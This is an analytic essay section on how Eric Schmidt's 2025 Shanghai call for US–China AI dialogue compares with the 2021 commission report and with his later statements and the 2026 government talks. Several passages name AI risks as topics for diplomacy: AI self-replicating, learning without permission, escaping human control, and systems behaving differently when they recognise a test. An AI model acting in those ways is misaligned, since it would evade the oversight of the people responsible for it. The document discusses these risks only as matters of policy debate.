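The organisers' press release is the fullest account, but the organisers had an obvious interest in showing that a prominent American supported cooperation with China. GlobeNewswire's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Joins a Fireside Chat at 2025 WAIC* (2025), which an Italian news agency carried as sponsored content, is the same text, so these versions are a single source.

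Several of the news reports overlap in a similar way. Li's (2025) Chinese-language article, *【2025WAIC】施密特与沈向洋议AI*, matches long passages in China Daily and most of Tang's report, often sentence for sentence. They probably drew on one Chinese text, so their agreement adds little corroboration.

Some of the quotations are probably translations back into English. The Kissinger line ends with "they can reach an agreement" in China Daily, "an agreement can be reached" in Tang's report and "agreement is possible" in Geopolitechs, and Schmidt is unlikely to have said all three. In Li's article, he asks whether AI *néng* control weapons. This Chinese verb can mean either "is able to" or "may". China Daily translated it as "can", which makes the question about technology, and Geopolitechs as "should", which makes it about policy. It would therefore be unwise to rely much on the exact wording.

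Some later accounts seem to credit Schmidt with more than he said. Tang wrote that Schmidt thought the two countries could promote an "AI technology alliance", but the Chinese article says only that they could handle AI problems in a way similar to the opening of relations. NetEase's *WAIC 2025* (2025), a user-uploaded article on a Chinese news platform, quotes him as saying, "Let competition drive progress, and cooperation define the bottom line." The quote closely resembles the Chinese article's headline, but that article does not attribute the line to him.

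Concordia AI, whose staff attended the opening ceremony, provides the best check on these accounts. Its summary is fairly independent, although it held its own forum at the conference. Concordia confirms that Schmidt and Shum both called for US–China cooperation to keep the world stable and AI under human control, so that central point is well supported. Details that appear in only one account, such as the personnel exchanges and non-proliferation work that Concordia reported, are less certain.

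### The 2021 report and the 2025 remarks compared

Some of the differences below reflect the occasion for each statement. The final report told Congress and federal agencies what to do, and fifteen commissioners had to agree on it. In Shanghai, Schmidt spoke only for himself, as a guest at a conference backed by the Chinese government. He had good reason to be polite there, and didn't need to explain which American department should lead the talks.

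| | Final report, March 2021 | Schmidt in Shanghai, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of talks | Work on shared problems, raise concerns about China's conduct, avoid accidental war | Keep the world stable, prevent war, keep AI under human control |
| Conditions for talks | Invest at home, protect technology and line up allies first | Share a goal, then build trust gradually |
| Subjects | Climate, health, data, standards, military escalation | AI control of weapons, self-replication, learning without permission |
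| Autonomous weapons | No global ban; human authorisation and careful testing | Talks on AI control of weapons; no recorded position on a ban |
| Role of values | Democratic values separate the United States from China | Developers should build human values into AI |
| Who should set the rules | The United States and its allies, with pressure on China to follow international norms | The United States, China and other countries together |

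The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted talks partly to change China's behaviour, through a dialogue that "presses China to abide by international norms". In the accounts from Shanghai, Schmidt treated the two countries as equals with the same problem. However, the commission had already proposed a Strategic Security Dialogue in 2021 to prevent war, so that part of his case was not new.

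The commission wanted the United States to strengthen itself before it cooperated, while Schmidt's only condition in Shanghai was a common goal. This difference may be smaller in practice than it appears. An American speaker in Shanghai was unlikely to say that his country should get stronger first, and in April Schmidt had still given Congress a long list of ways to do that. His emphasis on trust is more surprising, because the deterrence plan in his March 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, did not depend on trust. In this respect, his Shanghai remarks are further from that paper than from the commission's report.

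The subjects changed more clearly. The commission wanted the scientific dialogue to cover AI, biotechnology and any other technology both sides agreed on, and it was concerned about how people and governments would use them. The subjects in Shanghai included self-replication and learning without permission, which an AI system might do whether or not its owner wanted it to. The commission's plan already included personnel exchanges and regular meetings, and in Concordia AI's account it was Shum who called for regular dialogue channels in Shanghai. Schmidt's proposals were much vaguer than the commission's, which had named a lead department and asked for milestones.

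Schmidt seems to have said less about autonomous weapons in Shanghai than he had at Harvard in November 2024, when he suggested that the United States and China restrict them. The accounts from Shanghai mention AI control of weapons only as a subject for talks. The commission could have accepted that, because its Strategic Security Dialogue would have covered the same subject.

The two statements differ most on values. The commissioners saw the competition as one over values and wanted technology standards to reflect democratic ones. In Shanghai, Schmidt called values the core issue in governing AI, but he meant the values that developers should give to machines. This leaves out the possibility that American and Chinese developers could agree that AI needs human values and still disagree about whether it should criticise a government or help the police to identify protesters. WAIC ended its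 account by warning that humanity could lose control of technology without "a shared moral framework", but did not explain how the two countries would agree on one.

The commission wanted the United States to lead "a favorable international AI order" with its allies. Schmidt wanted decisions on the most dangerous systems to come from discussion, "not unilateral decisions", in the press release's words. His position differs from the White House plan, which emphasises American leadership. It is also not quite China's position, since the accounts do not report him endorsing the United Nations as the main channel or Li Qiang's new organisation. They suggest he wanted a direct understanding between Washington and Beijing that other countries would join, which resembles the arms control talks of Kissinger's time.

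### Loss of control as a shared danger

The main addition since 2021 is the idea that both countries could lose control of AI and should talk for that reason. The commission had insisted on human control in one case, the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Schmidt extended that requirement to advanced AI in general. He had already made most of this argument before Shanghai. *Superintelligence Strategy* warned that loss of control could harm everyone, and his April testimony called separately for human control and for dialogue with China. In Shanghai he made human control a reason for the dialogue.

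Hinton argued this more fully in his speech the same day, which Geopolitechs published. He expected cooperation on cyberattacks, lethal weapons and misinformation to be difficult because countries' interests differ there. But he said no government wants AI to take over, so a country that learned how to prevent it would probably tell the others. He also thought the methods for making AI benevolent were separate from those for making it smart, so countries could share the first and keep the second secret. On this view, Schmidt's list combines one hard subject, weapons, with two on which agreement should be easier.

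It may not be possible to separate safety methods from the technology each country wants to protect. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, asked Hinton in a later discussion whether one method could keep AI benevolent at every level of intelligence. Hinton replied that the methods would probably have to change as systems got smarter, and that nobody yet knew how. If the best safety methods depend on the details of the most advanced systems, sharing them could reveal some of that technology.

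Even if governments share a real interest in controlling AI, their wish to be first works against it. Zheng Nanning, a Chinese academician who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, told the same forum that faster deployment could bring a country temporary strategic advantages while weakening human oversight, according to Concordia AI. Schmidt's own remarks at Harvard about small leads suggest the same tension, but the accounts of his conversation with Shum do not show how he thought governments could resist the temptation to race ahead.

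### What the accounts do not record

None of the accounts mentions Schmidt discussing export controls, Taiwan or Chinese surveillance. They also don't mention him repeating that the United States must win, or proposing that it slow its own AI development.

Some of these omissions are better evidence than others of what Schmidt did not say. The organisers and Chinese newspapers had little reason to report a defence of export controls or a complaint about surveillance, so he might have made either without it being recorded. They had strong reason to report a concession, since China's action plan called for countries to "reduce and eliminate technological barriers". If the man who chaired the US commission had agreed that the chip restrictions should be lifted, or offered a slower American programme, it would probably have been the headline, so he most likely did neither.

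## What Schmidt said afterwards and how the change was read, August 2025 to December 2026

After Shanghai, Schmidt went back to writing about competition. On 19 August 2025, less than four weeks after the conference opened, he and Selina Xu, a researcher on Chinese technology, published an essay in the New York Times called "Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I." They had seen grandparents and small children crowding around the robots at WAIC, and they thought Chinese people and companies were putting AI to use while American firms spent heavily on AGI. In a passage quoted in New Savanna's blog post *NYTimes on AI* (2025), they warned that by fixating on AGI "our nation risks falling behind China".

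In April Schmidt had told Congress to expect superintelligence perhaps within a decade. Now he and Xu called the timing of AGI uncertain and cited a survey of 475 AI researchers, more than three-quarters of whom doubted that current methods would produce it. They also contrasted the "doomsday warnings" of some Silicon Valley technologists with Chinese companies' work building AI into hospitals and cars. Someone can play down superhuman AI and still want governments to discuss it, but the tone was very different from Schmidt's recent call for the two countries to discuss AI that copies itself.

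He developed the argument on the All-In podcast on 24 September. According to Benzinga's *US Could Lose AI Race To China, Warns Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2025), he had assumed China was pursuing AGI as hard as the United States was, but found that "they're really doing something more different than I thought". He believed American chip controls and a shortage of capital had slowed China's work on AGI and led its companies to concentrate on consumer apps and robots. He also expected much of the world to adopt Chinese models because they are open.

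Schmidt then wrote two articles for TIME. In *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, Schmidt (2025) warned of "winning the AI frontier and still losing the AI era". He cited a poll in which 60% of Chinese employees used AI at least weekly, against 37% of American workers. He wanted more electricity for data centres, better training for workers and a renewed American lead in open-source AI. In March 2026, Schmidt and Xu (2026) wrote in *China Could Dominate the Physical AI Future* that China had accounted for over 80% of the humanoid robots installed in 2025. They argued that whichever country deploys robots faster collects more data and can use it to build better robots. The commission had similarly claimed that leads in AI compound, but in this case China was ahead.

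Neither TIME article mentions government talks. The second suggests that American companies might form joint ventures with Chinese firms to relearn manufacturing, a kind of cooperation, but one meant to help the United States catch up.

### The Washington expo of May 2026

Schmidt returned to the subject of agreements with China at the AI+ Expo, which the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) holds in Washington. Chinese reports correctly dated his remarks to May 2026. SCSP (2026) posted the recording on 13 May, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *From Funding to Foundries* (2026) lists a panel at the same expo on 7 May. *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, called it the second expo, but by Fortune's (2025) count the second was in June 2025.

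The fullest text of Schmidt's remarks is a machine transcript, Sozai's *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, which garbles some names but is clear on the main points. Schmidt said he had strongly supported limits on China's access to chips, but that the policy was "largely beginning to not work" because Chinese engineers had found ways to work around weaker hardware. He said that a year earlier he had thought China was one to two years behind, but he now put the gap at less than six months.

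Schmidt liked having "real competitors", but he didn't like China spreading open models around the world, because they were "largely uncontrolled and not controlled in any way by us". One of his two complaints was about safety, since somebody could add dangerous abilities to an open model such as DeepSeek V4 and nobody would know. With the big American models, he said, "we know who to call", because a company controls each of them.

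The other complaint, about who sets the rules, came up when an audience member asked about human-centred AI. Schmidt expected most of the world's models to be Chinese eventually, because open ones are cheaper, and he asked what would happen if their developers had trained them on different values. He guessed that his listeners favoured "Western liberal values", including free expression and the rights of women and minorities. "I like the US ones," he said. According to the accounts from Shanghai, he had called values the core issue in governing AI without saying whose. His answer in Washington was much closer to the commission's view that the competition was about values.

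Speaking to this national security audience, he nonetheless supported talks. He recalled that Kissinger had feared an unstable AI competition and had started a track two dialogue with China (unofficial talks among experts and former officials), which was still going. He said an agreement between two rivals to limit AI might not last, because each can gain a large advantage by secretly breaking it. He compared this to OPEC, the group of oil exporters, whose members are always tempted to pump more than they have promised. He said governments did not yet have a language for dealing with this, but the Trump administration wanted to start work on it, "which I think is very welcome".

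This was a more sceptical case for diplomacy than the one he had made in Shanghai, in which a common goal was supposed to lead to trust, and trust to agreement. He also addressed a difficulty raised by his 2024 Harvard remarks, that if small leads matter a great deal, even a little cheating could be important. He left open how governments could prevent it.

In late June a clip of the talk spread on Chinese social media, where viewers paid more attention to the complaint than to the diplomacy. 观察者网's *我们不喜欢中国AI， 因为不受美国控制”谷歌前CEO发言在外网炸锅了* (2026) reported in its headline that he disliked Chinese AI because it was outside American control. Sina's commentary *谷歌前 CEO：我不喜欢中国 AI，因为他们开源，不能被我们控制* (2026) discussed the clip alongside what it presented as an American company's campaign for tighter export controls. Both headlines left out his worry that nobody controls open models, though IT之家 included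 it. They were otherwise fair, since he had plainly said that he minded the lack of American control.

### The San Francisco remarks of October 2026

On 22 October 2026 Schmidt spoke at the Masters of Scale summit, a business conference in San Francisco. According to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026), he said that China trailed the United States in AI by about six months, had an advantage in cost and speed of deployment, and would supply the AI models that most countries use. He reportedly added that the competition was not zero-sum, that China was not America's enemy, and that the two should pursue rational dialogue and cooperation.

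This account is so far uncorroborated. It is a short text accompanying a video, and the Chinese state owns the newspaper. Much of it is still plausible, because Schmidt had given the six-month figure and the prediction about Chinese models in May, and had been saying since at least 2019 that China was a competitor and not an enemy. The phrases about zero-sum competition and rational dialogue are less certain, because they are common in Chinese diplomacy and the newspaper paraphrased him instead of quoting him.

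### The government talks of 2026

On 19 May, about two weeks after the expo, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China and the US would launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Ma, Wang and Chen, 2026, *Why AI cooperation between China and the US matters*). Progress was slow at first, and in July one contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments published at Stanford, described the dialogue as "still taking shape".

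On 20 September the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that they discussed AI as well as trade, but gave no details. Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, made a state visit to the United States later that month. Afterwards, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a China–US AI Dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange planned for November.

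The agenda overlapped with what Schmidt had asked for. Ahead of the visit, an opinion article in The Jakarta Post (2026) described the planned discussions as mainly about keeping powerful models safe and away from terrorists and criminals, his worry at the expo. Xi had also warned about "loss of control" over AI in his speech to WAIC in July. In the DigiChina collection, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, called this his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically, but cautioned that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology. If so, the two sides may agree less than they appear to about keeping humans in control, the shared goal on which Schmidt had built his case in Shanghai.

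American experts disagreed about how far the talks could go. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggested technical exchanges, for instance on how to test systems that behave differently when they recognise a test. These could make AI safer without binding either country. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, did not think arms control was a suitable model yet. He said the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. That is a problem for Schmidt's approach, which draws heavily on Kissinger's diplomacy.

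There is no evidence that Schmidt brought about the talks. When he welcomed the administration's interest in early May, he was describing a decision that officials seemed to have already made. Other people had also been working towards such talks for years. R. David Edelman, a guest on the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026), had spent seven years in a separate track two dialogue on AI and national security.

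### Explanations for the change

Few independent observers wrote about the Shanghai conversation itself, and most of the coverage only recounted it. Several of the explanations below are possibilities that nobody seems to have argued for publicly.

Chinese official media presented Schmidt as a straightforward supporter of cooperation. Fan (2025), in *Cooperation on AI hailed at WAIC*, introduced him to readers of China Daily as a former Google chief and a witness to business competition, but did not mention the commission. The Shanghai government's *How can China and the US shape the future of AI together* (2025) noted his optimism about "building trust from the ground up". Neither mentioned that he had earlier taken a different position. But within five months he was telling Americans how to win the AI race, and by the following summer Chinese commentators were attacking him for wanting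 American control.

The political scientist Henry Farrell gave the most substantial independent reading in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a response to the New York Times essay published on Programmable Mutter the day the essay appeared. Farrell credited Schmidt with doing more than anyone else to shape a "New Washington Consensus" of four beliefs: that competition with China is everything, that AGI is close, that whoever reaches it first will probably win, and that control of advanced chips is America's great advantage. Farrell argued that if AGI is not close, much of the case for holding China back despite such serious drawbacks disappears, and that Schmidt seemed to be coming to that conclusion.

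Farrell was right that the essay broke with what Schmidt had been saying a few months earlier, but the break did not last. In December Schmidt wrote that AGI "could shift the global balance of power" and that the United States should consolidate its advantage in the most advanced AI. At the expo he called the AI revolution "under hyped". He lost confidence in the chip controls but never gave up the first belief on Farrell's list. Doubts about AGI would also be an unlikely reason for asking China to discuss machines that escape human control.

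Schmidt's position may also have changed little. The commission had proposed two sets of talks with China in 2021, and he was calling for both competition and collaboration even before that. This reading explains well why he moved between the two after Shanghai, but less well why he raised new subjects there, such as AI that copies itself.

A shrinking American lead could have made Schmidt keener on diplomacy, since a country that expects to lose its advantage has more to gain from agreed limits. This would explain his remarks in May 2026 better than his call for dialogue in Shanghai. By his later account, he thought in the spring of 2025 that China was one to two years behind, and as the gap closed over the following months he wrote about catching up in robots and open models. His remarks at Harvard also suggest that a narrow lead can make racing seem more urgent. But an American government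 cannot police Chinese open models by itself, and in May 2026 he said that dealing with the danger "requires multi-stakeholder agreement".

Schmidt's fear of losing control of AI, which he had voiced before the conference, explains the Shanghai agenda more directly, but it did not dominate what he said later. The August essay expressed impatience with warnings of doom, and at the expo he talked mostly about misuse, such as cyberattacks and a lone terrorist with an altered model. Both dangers are reasons to talk to China, but misuse requires only that the AI do what a malicious person tells it.

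Schmidt may have suited his words to his listeners. In Shanghai he praised openness before mentioning its risks, and he spoke of values in general terms. In Washington he complained that open Chinese models were outside American control, and he spoke of American values. This cannot explain everything, because the audience at the expo would have been content with talk of winning, and he still brought up agreements with China and welcomed the administration's interest in them.

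Commercial interest could explain the competitive side of his advice. In 2020, when lawmakers were considering breaking up the largest technology companies, Schmidt, a large shareholder in one of them, said the government should make sure that American companies dominate globally, as Vanian reported. His later advice is open to the same suspicion. He urged the armed forces to move towards drones and praised their plans for classified data centres, and he told the expo audience that he had a company in Ukraine and had started a data-centre business. It is harder to see what he would gain from talks about human control of AI. Calmer relations might help his comparatively small Chinese investments, but nobody has produced evidence that those investments affected what he said in Shanghai.
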